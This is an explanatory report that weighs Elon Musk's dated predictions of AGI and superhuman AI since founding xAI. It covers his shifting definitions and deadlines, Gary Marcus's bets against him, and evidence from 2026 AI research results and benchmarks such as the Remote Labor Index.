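# Elon Musk's dated predictions of AGI and superhuman AI since the founding of xAI

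## Musk, xAI and the thresholds he puts dates on

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and in 2023 he founded xAI, which develops large AI models. In interviews and in posts on X, the social network he bought in 2022, he has repeatedly named years by which AI will be smarter than any one person, and other years by which it will be smarter than all people combined. Some of those years have passed. Judging his record takes care because he has changed the predicted event as well as the date, and he usually hedges.

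Before founding xAI, Musk co-founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. He and Sam Altman, among others, started it in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory to develop AI for the public's benefit. Musk left its board in 2018. OpenAI then set up a profit-seeking arm and took billions of dollars from Microsoft, and Musk became one of its loudest critics. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, alleging that its leaders had abandoned the founding mission.

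Musk founded xAI on March 9, 2023, according to Greverse's *SpaceX Acquires xAI in Historic $1.25 Trillion Merger* (2026), and introduced it to the public that July. Its main product is Grok, a family of models best known as a chatbot. xAI has since been part of two mergers between firms that Musk controls. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, dates xAI's acquisition of X to March 28, 2025, and SpaceX's acquisition of xAI to February 2, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), citing people familiar with the second deal, reports that it valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX went public in June 2026. Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reports that Musk said in May that xAI would stop being a separate company, and that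 xAI announced its new name, SpaceXAI, on July 6.

Musk sells the technology he is forecasting. On the terms in the June prospectus, he would hold about 82 percent of the votes in SpaceX after the share sale, and investors who believe his dates have a reason to pay more for the shares. That doesn't make the dates wrong, but it gives readers a reason to check exactly what he predicted.

### Three thresholds

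Most of the predictions concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly means AI with human-level ability in all areas. Researchers do not agree on a more exact definition. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) called the term "stubbornly amorphous" and noted that some computer scientists avoid it altogether. The article followed an interview in which Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived. Huang was using a definition from the podcaster Lex Fridman, based on AI building a company worth a billion dollars, and added that the company would not have to stay worth that much. The glossary in SpaceX's prospectus has no entry for AGI, although it has one for "Kardashev Type II" (a civilization that uses the full energy output of its star).

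Musk has used at least two definitions. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, when to expect AGI "if you define" it as AI "smarter than the smartest human", as quoted by BusinessLIVE (2024). This report calls this the one-human threshold. In *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI*, Rani Molla calls AGI a "squishy term" and understands Musk to typically use it in this sense.

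By October 2025 Musk had another definition of AGI, the computer-work threshold. *AI #139*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, records it as AI "capable of doing anything a human with a computer can do", though not smarter than all humans combined.

The all-humans threshold is AI that exceeds the combined intelligence of all humans, which the October definition expressly leaves out. Musk has also used the phrase "digital superintelligence" loosely for both the one-human and the all-humans threshold.

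All three thresholds are ambiguous. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of Musk's forecasts, understood the one-human claim to mean that AI will do any intellectual work that any human can do. On that reading, the claim is false if the best people can do even one piece of intellectual work that AI can't. A softer reading compares the AI with one person at a time. No physicist is also a leading translator and a leading tax lawyer, so a system might beat every individual on a broad set of tests while still losing to the specialist in each field. Musk's words fit the softer reading at least as well, since people call someone "smarter" for overall ability, without requiring them to be better at everything. Under the strict reading, AI could reach the threshold years later.

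The computer-work threshold is ambiguous because "a human" could mean an ordinary office worker or the best programmer or film editor, and the office worker sets a much lower bar. The scope of the work is fairly clear, since it includes bookkeeping, coding and design but not cooking or nursing. The threshold is also close to a product that SpaceX is developing, a platform named Macrohard. According to the SpaceX prospectus, Macrohard should emulate digital workflows and create a software company that AI operates entirely.

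The all-humans threshold is the hardest to pin down because there is no agreed way to add up the intelligence of eight billion people. In the conversation with Tangen, Musk spoke of the total "sentient compute" of AI exceeding all humans. Marcus transcribed the remark in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* and asked what sentient compute was. If Musk meant raw computation, the test is to multiply an estimate for one brain by the world's population and compare the result with the computing capacity of the world's data centers. Building enough data centers would then meet the threshold, regardless of what the AI could do. If he meant ability, AI would have to outperform humanity working together, with all its universities and companies, which is a far stronger claim.

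A system could pass one threshold and fail another:

- **Computer-work but not one-human.** An AI does the screen work of a competent bookkeeper, programmer or paralegal without help. If "a human" means an ordinary worker, it passes. Leading mathematicians still outthink it.
- **One-human but not computer-work.** An AI out-reasons every living person on written problems, yet loses the thread of a month-long project that runs through email, spreadsheets and video-editing software.
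- **One-human but not all-humans.** An AI beats every individual, but each copy costs so much to run that its owner can afford only a thousand. Eight billion people still get more thinking done.
- **All-humans but not one-human.** Vast data centers run mediocre chatbots. Their total computation exceeds that of all human brains, and no single chatbot matches a good physicist.

The last case depends on the raw-computation reading, and Musk probably doesn't have it in mind. Still, his April 2024 wording allows it.

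### What makes a dated prediction checkable

Others can check a prediction only if it has a deadline, a probability and resolution criteria (a test, agreed in advance, of whether the event happened).

In the April 2024 conversation, Musk said AI would reach the one-human threshold "probably next year, within two years" and also, in Marcus's transcript, "probably around the end of next year". The first phrase gives a deadline of April 2026 and the second about December 2025, so a critic will naturally pick the earlier date and a defender the later one.

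A probability makes it possible to score the forecaster. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 70 percent to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.7² = 0.49, and someone who gives it 95 percent scores 0.90. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 that a person always gets by saying 50 percent to everything.

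Musk seldom gives a probability, and the words he uses instead vary widely in strength. With "my guess is", from the same conversation, he offers a best estimate and concedes that he could easily be wrong. "Probably" commits him to something above 50 percent, but how far above is unclear. "May" commits him to almost nothing. He told the Economist that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years", which would not be false even if AI made no progress at all. People often drop such hedges when they repeat a prediction. The workplace analyst Josh Bersin quotes the "may" accurately in *Elon Musk Believes AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence In Five Years*, but the title omits it. At other times Musk hardly hedges at all. In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported in January, he said he was "confident" that AI would surpass humanity's combined intelligence by 2030, so a miss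 would count against him much more.

One failed "probably" is real evidence that a forecaster is overconfident, but it falls well short of proof. Suppose the word means 70 percent. A well-calibrated forecaster would then miss three times in ten. If an overconfident forecaster misses eight times in ten, a miss is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times as likely to come from the overconfident one. A reader who initially thought it equally likely that they were dealing with either forecaster should now be about 73 percent sure that it is the overconfident one.

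Three independent misses would raise the ratio to about 19 to 1, but Musk's misses are not independent. If human-level AI takes longer than he thinks, all of his early dates fail for the same reason, so three missed dates for one event count for less than three for unrelated events.

Resolution criteria are what Musk's predictions most often lack. The best example of somebody trying to supply them comes from before xAI existed.

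### The 2029 statement and the bet against it

On May 30, 2022, Musk tweeted to Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that 2029 felt like "a pivotal year" and added, "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then." He hoped for people on Mars by then too. The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) quotes the tweet in full. Musk had earlier warned an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon", but he gave no date.

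The tweet is a useful baseline for Musk's later predictions, though it doesn't define AGI. Its deadline, read generously, is the end of 2029, about seven and a half years after the tweet. "I'd be surprised" suggests a high probability, perhaps 80 percent or more.

Marcus replied the next day with an open letter. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, began with Musk's record: in 2015 Musk had said that truly self-driving cars were two years away, and he had said much the same every year since. The technical argument was about rare events. AI systems of the time learned from enormous amounts of data, so they did well in common situations and badly in unusual ones, where data is scarce. Progress on the common cases therefore made the whole problem look nearer to solved than it was. Marcus added that intelligence is many different abilities, that engineers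 had no good method for building and debugging such complex systems, and that seven years "might well not be enough" to invent the missing tools and get them into use. (The critic hedged as well.)

Marcus then offered to bet $100,000. The letter defined AGI as a flexible, general intelligence whose "resourcefulness and reliability" match or exceed those of people, and turned this into five tests, which Marcus had adapted from work with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Musk would win if, in 2029, AI could do at least three of these:

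1. watch a film and explain accurately who the characters are, what they want and where they conflict;
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions of the same kind, going beyond the literal text;
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by working with a non-expert, without merely gluing existing libraries together;
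5. take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form that a computer can verify.

In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to pass all three, since three separate systems would not count as general.

These criteria are far better than none, though someone would still have had to judge what counted as "reliably" or "competent". Marcus invited Musk to settle the ground rules with him. The criteria also set a lower bar than the definition Musk adopted later. Most adults can follow a film or a novel, and a system that passed those two tests and the coding test would win the bet even if it were far from being smarter than the smartest human. Only the cooking test needs a robot, so software alone could win.

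The entrepreneur and writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and within days others had raised the pool to $500,000. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported that Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, had offered to host the bet, and that Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, thought the tests would mark real progress. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, told Marcus that the definition was fine. VentureBeat quoted Marcus as saying it would be "terrific fun" if Musk responded. On June 7, a week after the letter, Marcus noted that Musk had not replied.

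When Musk didn't respond, Wadhwa and Marcus argued that he should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his pronouncements were "off-the-cuff hunches". They also suspected that talk of imminent AGI helped Tesla by distracting from the faults of its self-driving software. Musk's silence doesn't prove that he doubted his prediction, because very rich people ignore most public challenges, half a million dollars meant little to him, and he had never agreed that the five tests captured what he meant. But the terms should have appealed to anyone who would be surprised if the prediction failed. At even money and an 80 percent chance of winning, a $500,000 stake has an expected profit of $300,000, which he could have given away. By not answering, Musk also passed up the chance to say which tests he would accept, and his 2029 statement still has none. In later years, Marcus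 offered him larger bets with much shorter deadlines.

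## The 2023 predictions: superintelligence in five or six years, inventive AI in under three

On July 12, 2023, within hours of announcing xAI, Musk joined two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher, for an audio discussion on Twitter. He told them he would be "surprised" if digital superintelligence had not arrived within five or six years, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk says ‘digital superintelligence’ could exist in 5–6 years*. His prediction therefore runs to July 2028 or July 2029.

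In July 2023, he also defined digital superintelligence as AI that is "smarter than any human, at anything". The words "at anything" favor the strict reading of this one-human threshold, with no exceptions. He called being smarter than the sum of all humans "a higher bar". NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China* gives one of his reasons, which is that people have computers and phones, so AI would have to beat humans aided by their machines.

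Musk's forecast was largely unchanged from before he started xAI. In 2022 he had said he would be "surprised" if AGI had not arrived by 2029. *Elon Musk's xAI aims to find out* (The Decoder, 2023) reports that he again thought 2029 realistic for AGI at xAI's launch talk, the same week as this forecast. Neither Fox Business nor NBC San Diego quotes a technical argument for the forecast, and Musk and the congressmen spent much of their hour on China and regulation. Musk told them he would pause advanced AI if he could, but thought that unrealistic and had decided to build a "maximally curious" AI of his own. Khanna remarked that he hadn't realized superintelligence would come so fast.

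In early December 2026, 19 months remain before the earlier deadline and 31 before the later one, so the July prediction is still open.

### The DealBook statement

Less than five months later, Musk gave a much earlier date. On November 29, 2023, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed him at the New York Times DealBook Summit and asked how soon AGI would come, noting that Musk had "famously" admitted to overstating how quickly things happen. Musk first clarified that they meant AI "smarter than the smartest human at anything". His examples, according to Rev's (2023) transcript, were AI that could write a novel as good as one of J. K. Rowling's, or "discover new physics, or invent new technology". He estimated that such AI was "less than three years" away.

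The deadline was therefore November 29, 2026. Musk used the same definition as in July, so he had brought the same event forward by 19 to 31 months, and he didn't explain why. The interview took place just after OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman and then taken him back, and Musk suspected that the company had found something dangerous. When Sorkin asked whether OpenAI had discovered something, he answered, "That'd be my guess." He also said that nobody he had talked to knew why the board had acted. If the events at OpenAI did shorten his estimate, they were weak evidence for the change.

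The statement is still one of the easiest to check that Musk has made about AI, mainly because its examples are things an AI would produce, which a critic can look for. It also gives a single deadline, "less than three years", with only a light hedge, "I would say". In the same interview, he said that by the time courts decide the copyright lawsuits against AI companies "we'll have digital God", a prediction with no date and no test.

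Musk offered the three examples as illustrations of the one-human threshold. Doing all three wouldn't prove that an AI had crossed it, because people might still beat the AI at other things. He also didn't say how much help the AI could have, which affects nearly every case below.

### New technology

By a very loose definition, AI could already "invent new technology" when Musk made his prediction. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a system built only to find faster ways to multiply matrices, found them for certain matrices. Musk must have meant something harder if he was predicting anything new, such as a general-purpose model solving a problem that had resisted experts.

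The attack on HAWK fits that description. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate to become a US standard, and two years of expert review had not broken it. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that in effect halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength as an exponent, so a key that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take about 2⁶⁴. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

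Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes one of the prompts from Anthropic's cryptography work, in which the researcher told the model to skip the "low hanging fruit" and added that "we want proper research to find genuinely hard findings". The prompt sets a standard, as an ambitious supervisor might for a doctoral student, but supplies no mathematics. The researcher may have given more substantial help elsewhere, but a person who found this attack under such instructions would get the credit for it.

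The attack counts as a new "technology" in the ordinary sense of the word, because it is a new method that does something nobody could do before. By that standard, this part of the prediction came true four months before the deadline. Some readers will object that breaking a scheme is not inventing one, and anyone who had an engine or a drug in mind will want more.

The second case is weaker. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Finding an enzyme system that already exists in nature is a discovery. The system becomes a technology only if someone puts it to use, and as of early October nobody knew what it does.

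Credit for the discovery is also in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had steered the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them.

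Both could be right, since two groups searching similar data can find the same enzymes. But if people pointed the agents toward the right part of the databases, the AI contributed only a very fast search, which is not what Musk predicted. The HAWK case doesn't have this problem, because no one has come forward with an earlier version of the attack. Until someone publishes a fuller record of who told the agents what, the enzyme adds little support for Musk's prediction.

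### New physics

The strongest physics result of 2026 is a proof that the full quantum version of Yang-Mills theory exists as a consistent mathematical object. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed this type of theory in 1954, and it later became the basis of the Standard Model, the accepted account of particles and forces. Physicists had calculated with such theories for decades without that proof. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a physics blog post, calls this a longstanding problem in mathematical physics and dates OpenAI's announcement of a solution to the week before the post was published on November 6.

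A committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, checked the proof. A computer had already verified its logic in Lean, a language for formal proofs, but the committee still had to determine whether the theorem was the right one. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explained that in early November the committee was comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones. By November 25, the committee had found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructs is Yang-Mills theory, and had written stronger tests, which the submission passed. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

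OpenAI's claims go beyond this one theorem. *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from KITP, the Santa Barbara institute where Gross works, describes a result that also concerns quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together) and completions of the Standard Model. The committee released the rest of OpenAI's material on November 25 without assessing it.

Particle physicists usually use "new physics" to mean particles or forces beyond the Standard Model, and a proof like this adds none. It shows that a theory they already trusted is sound. An earlier result is more modest but closer to physics in the everyday sense. In February 2026 OpenAI and physicists from four institutions reported that a certain interaction between gluons, which carry the strong nuclear force, can happen under special conditions, although many physicists had expected that it could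 not. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 proposed the formula, an internal OpenAI model proved it, and the human authors verified it. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, calls the finding "genuinely new" but raises the question of how far the method generalizes.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon took only hours to help overturn a 59-year-old conjecture about magnetic fields in fusion reactors, according to *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors* (Udinmwen, 2026).

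The most ambitious claim appeared four days before Musk's deadline. General relativity describes gravity well at large scales, but the usual way of turning it into a quantum theory produces infinities in the calculations. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposed a way to avoid these infinities and derive the known formula for the entropy of black holes. Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist with colleagues at OpenAI, credits "detailed, back and forth collaboration" with GPT-6 Astra over many months for several of the calculations and proofs. The collaboration used about 400 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which OpenAI paid for.

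If correct, the proposal would be new physics by almost anyone's standard, but other physicists quickly found gaps in it. The central argument concerns a bounded region of spacetime, whose size Chandrasekaran measures with a "gravitational clock". The clock's reading increases when gravitational radiation crosses the region's boundary. Chandrasekaran sets an upper limit on the reading and argues that only a finite number of independent quantum states are compatible with that limit.

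Mogni (2026), in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*, dated November 29, the day of Musk's deadline, replied that the original paper establishes neither that any states fit nor that their number is finite. Mogni proved that in a simplified version of the theory, the clock's lowest possible reading grows without limit at finer levels of detail, so eventually no state fits under any given ceiling. Physicists often handle this kind of problem by subtracting the contribution of empty space. Mogni showed that, under certain assumptions, infinitely many states fit when the clock is corrected this way. Mogni leaves open whether the full theory avoids both outcomes.

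The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim was blunter. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), he called Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but wrote that the paper "doesn't even come close" to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. Oppenheim had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of approach and check the paper against each. They listed 21 and judged that the paper solves one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and never mentions the other seven. Oppenheim did not check every detail of that count and works on a competing theory, but Mogni's objections support the same conclusion and don't depend on the count. A third physicist, Peter Woit, called the paper a "publicity stunt", according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026).

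Chandrasekaran also lists work still to do, including an explicit calculation of how two gravitons scatter, which "would be an important test". For now the paper is a proposal, so it can't count toward Musk's prediction.

Oppenheim notes that a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, but "there is nothing like that for physics", which helps to explain the pattern. The Yang-Mills result survived scrutiny partly because it is mathematics about physics, and the committee could concentrate on whether the theorem was stated correctly. A proposed theory of nature needs years of argument and, in the end, experiments, so even if an AI had found one by the deadline, people might not have known.

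So AI discovered new results in physics well before November 2026. It had not discovered a new particle, force or law that other physicists accept. Musk said only "discover new physics", and the wording allows both readings. The weaker one deserves some weight, because most working physicists never discover a law of nature either. But he was illustrating AI smarter than the smartest human, which pulls toward the stronger one. (He later made a separate claim, that his own company's Grok would find new physics.)

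### A novel as good as Rowling's

The novel is the hardest of the three to judge because people disagree about what makes one good. Sales are a poor guide. A crime novel that J. K. Rowling published in 2013 under the name Robert Galbraith sold modestly until a newspaper revealed that she had written it, and then the same text became a bestseller. A better test is to have readers compare human and AI writing without knowing which is which.

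Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon ran such a test in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). They asked several leading AI models and writers with graduate training to produce passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors, the experts preferred the AI's passages, by a wide margin for faithfulness to the author's style and a smaller one for quality.

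Those models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the study probably understates what AI can do now. But it leaves most of Musk's example untested. The first Harry Potter book has about 77,000 words, some 170 times the length of the longest passages in the study. In a book that long, a writer has to plant clues and resolve them hundreds of pages later, and keep dozens of characters distinct. The models were also imitating authors who already had a style, whereas Rowling had to invent a world that readers wanted to return to. A fair test would use whole novels, and nobody appears to have published such a test.

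Musk made the claim, so the burden of proof is on its supporters, and three years later they can't point to a novel that meets it. On present evidence this part did not come true, though the lack of such a novel doesn't prove that AI can't write one.

### All three, or any one

The verdict on the whole statement depends partly on how "or" is read. "She can speak French or German" normally means that she can speak both. Read that way, Musk's statement predicted an AI that could do all three things, and the missing novel is enough to make the prediction wrong. If any one of the three is enough, the gluon formula fulfilled the prediction in February 2026, nine months early.

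It also depends on what counts as an AI having done something. If the AI must choose its own problem and finish without people, neither the HAWK attack nor the gluon formula qualifies. That standard seems too strict, since human scientists often work on problems that someone else chose, and colleagues check what they find. A more reasonable test is whether a person who made the same contribution would deserve to be an author. They would for the HAWK attack and the gluon formula, but for the enzyme it depends on how much the people at Anthropic told the agents.

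The first reading of "or" is more natural, particularly as Musk had just agreed with Sorkin that they were discussing AI smarter than the smartest human "at anything". By that standard he missed his deadline. But he was much closer on research than on fiction, and his 2023 answer was useful as a warning that AI would soon be making real discoveries.

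## Smarter than any human by the end of 2025

In March 2024, less than four months after the DealBook interview, Musk again moved up his predicted date for AI smarter than any one human. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who since the 1990s had forecast human-level AI by 2029, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI "will match any person" by that year. Musk replied on X that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'* quotes both men, and Modern Ghana's *‘AI will be smarter than all humans combined by 2029’* dates the post to March 13.

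"Next year" meant by December 31, 2025. At DealBook Musk had said "less than three years", a period that includes all of 2025, so the new statement didn't contradict the old one but brought the deadline forward by 11 months. Press reports in April made the change look bigger. The Irish Times (2024), which carried a Financial Times report, and Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, compared the new date with Musk's earlier forecast of 2029 and left out the one from DealBook.

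### The interview with Nicolai Tangen

Tangen interviewed Musk live on X on Monday, April 8, according to NBIM's *Elon Musk* (2024), the Norwegian fund's page for the episode. Tangen began by asking where the AI race stood. Musk described how fast the computing power devoted to AI was growing, and guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year".

Tangen then asked whether the race was about algorithms, people, computing power or chips. According to Metacast's *Elon Musk TROLLS Interviewer!!!* (2024), a machine transcript of the conversation, Musk sorted the inputs into hardware, people and data. On hardware, he said companies could not get enough Nvidia chips in 2023. In 2024 the shortage was shifting to voltage transformers, which step power from the grid down to a voltage that a data center can use. He expected electricity itself to be the limit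 in another year or two.

Musk thought AI had enough people, because talented physicists were moving into the field, but he worried more about data. He said the text of every book ever written would fit on one hard drive and was too little to train on. Developers would have to use synthetic (computer-generated) data or real-world video, where he thought Tesla had a big advantage.

He also said xAI needed about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train Grok 2, and 100,000 for Grok 3 and beyond, according to *Tesla's Musk predicts AI will be smarter than the smartest human*, a Reuters report on KSL.

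The Irish Times presents the forecast as conditional on enough electricity and hardware. In the interview, Musk gave the date without that condition and listed the shortages only when Tangen asked a further question. He may have had the condition in mind, but the forecast would still have failed, because he got the machines he had asked for. xAI switched on a cluster of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, then released Grok 3 the following February and Grok 4 in July 2025.

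Later in the conversation, Tangen asked when "proper AGI" would arrive, and Musk gave a looser date. If AGI meant AI smarter than the smartest human, he said, it was "probably next year, within two years". Two years from the interview is April 8, 2026, 14 weeks after the end of 2025. He expected AI to be smarter than all humans combined in about five years.

A fair verdict has to consider both dates. "Probably around the end of next year" is a central estimate. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will see about half of events arrive after the central estimate, so missing the end of 2025 counts only mildly against Musk. "Within two years" is an outer limit, which a forecaster should seldom miss.

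A margin of 14 weeks is very small for a forecast of almost 21 months about something nobody had ever built. According to Tangermann in *AI Will Be “Smarter Than the Smartest Human”*, Shane Legg of DeepMind was giving even odds of AGI by 2028, leaving half the probability for later years or never. Musk may well have said "within two years" without considering how much room for error it left him. If he meant it, he erred as much in giving such a narrow range as in choosing such an early date.

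### Restatements, with and without hedges

In May 2024 Logan Kilpatrick, who leads product for Google AI Studio, asked, "How long until AGI?" Musk replied, "Next year." Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) records the exchange, including Kilpatrick's response, "Big if true." This time Musk neither said "probably" nor defined AGI, so it is unclear from the post alone whether he was comparing AI to the smartest human or an average one.

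In late October, at an investment summit in Riyadh, Musk predicted that AI would be able to do anything a human can do within "the next year or two", as Fortune (2024) reported. The latest date this allows is October 2026, six months later than the one he had given Tangen. Read literally, the prediction is also broader, because it covers physical work such as plumbing and nursing as well as thinking.

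In December, Musk returned to the end of 2025, posting that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would "superset the intelligence of any single human" by then. The Russian outlet RT quoted the post in a report archived by News Sniffer.

"Increasingly likely" in that post means that Musk's estimate of the probability had risen, but it doesn't specify the probability. A rise from 10 to 20 percent would fit the words as well as one from 60 to 80, though a reader who remembers "probably" from April will naturally assume the second.

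The verb "superset" implies a strict test. In mathematics, a superset of a set contains everything in that set, so an AI whose abilities "superset" a person's can do everything that person can do. If that holds for any single human, the AI must at least match the best lawyer, the best novelist and the best physicist, each in their own field. This wording doesn't fit the softer reading of the one-human threshold, on which AI may lose to a specialist as long as it is better overall. Musk writes posts quickly, and one verb can't settle what he had meant in April. But it is consistent with his 2023 phrase "smarter than any human, at anything", so critics who held him to the strict reading had a basis in his own words.

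In July 2025, with less than six months to go, Musk said Grok 4 was "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously", as quoted by Fortune (2025). Even if accurate, that claim fell well short of being smarter than any human. By December, Gizmodo was reporting that he had told xAI's staff that the company might reach AGI as soon as 2026.

### The $10 million offer

Marcus, who had offered Musk the 2022 bet on AGI by 2029, offered him another the day after the Tangen interview. Marcus would win $1 million if AGI "superior to the smartest individual humans" had not arrived by the end of 2025. Moments later an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the stake to $10 million. The deadline was Musk's central date, so he would not have had the extra weeks that "within two years" allowed.

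A few days later, in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus wrote that, on a strict reading of the forecast, he would win the bet if even one intellectual task still needed a person. He guessed that there were hundreds of such tasks, perhaps millions, and added that it would be sensible for Musk to refuse the bet.

Marcus also listed tasks that AI would probably still fail at the deadline. Several need a body, such as riding a mountain bike through a forest, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen and babysitting. Musk could fairly have rejected those, since failing them would be weak evidence about whether AI is smarter than people. Other tasks are intellectual. An ordinary person can learn a new video game in a few hours, or summarize an unfamiliar film without making up events. A competent lawyer can write a brief that cites no imaginary cases. Marcus also included achievements of the most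 skilled people, namely books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and discoveries worthy of a Nobel. He thought AI might manage some of the tasks by the end of 2025, but not all.

Musk did not respond to the bet, and his representatives did not reply when The Wall Street Journal asked about it. On a prediction market that one of Marcus's readers set up, 93 percent expected him to refuse.

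Musk's failure to respond is easier to excuse than it was in 2022, because a single AI failure in any area would have lost him this bet. He could have won the earlier one without AI being superhuman at anything. Someone who sincerely believed the weaker reading of his forecast should still have declined the new terms.

Marcus later agreed to a better-specified bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. The bet covers ten set tasks, some taken from the 2024 list. Independent judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. Marcus explains in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that they must judge whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. That way AI doesn't fail a task merely because no company expected to profit from it.

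### Paid work: the Remote Labor Index

Two broad tests, one of paid work and one of mental abilities, appeared in October 2025, about ten weeks before Musk's year-end date.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them from the freelance platform Upwork. The work includes architecture, game development, product design, video production and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do it, and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the largest took more than 100 hours and cost more than $10,000.

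The researchers gave AI agents the same brief and files. Trained evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The evaluators did not use detailed checklists, because in early trials a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. They agreed with one another more than 94 percent of the time.

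The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, or about six of them.

That result is strong evidence against the claim that AI could do all the intellectual work people do. It is weaker evidence against the softer reading, because no individual could do all 240 projects either. The projects span 23 categories of work. If they were spread evenly, a freelancer who knew only one trade would complete about 4 percent, not far from 2.5 percent. Mazeika and colleagues say the comparison is with the remote economy as a whole, which combines many people's specialties.

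The researchers left out projects that evaluators could not easily judge in a web browser, including back-end programming, and projects that required talking to a client. Programming was one of AI's strengths in 2025, so leaving some of it out probably lowered the score, while leaving out conversations with clients may have raised it. AI agents in 2025 could rarely complete a whole job, but they could often do part of one well. Mazeika and colleagues cite a study by Patwardhan and colleagues in which AI came close to human performance on narrower tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web search.

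### Mental abilities: *A Definition of AGI*

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests abilities instead of products. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, the paper uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists developed from a century of human intelligence testing. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total, so a system that reaches the adult level in all ten scores 100 percent. The 33 authors include Marcus and others who are far more impressed by recent AI than he is.

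They scored OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and its GPT-5, from August 2025:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
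| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

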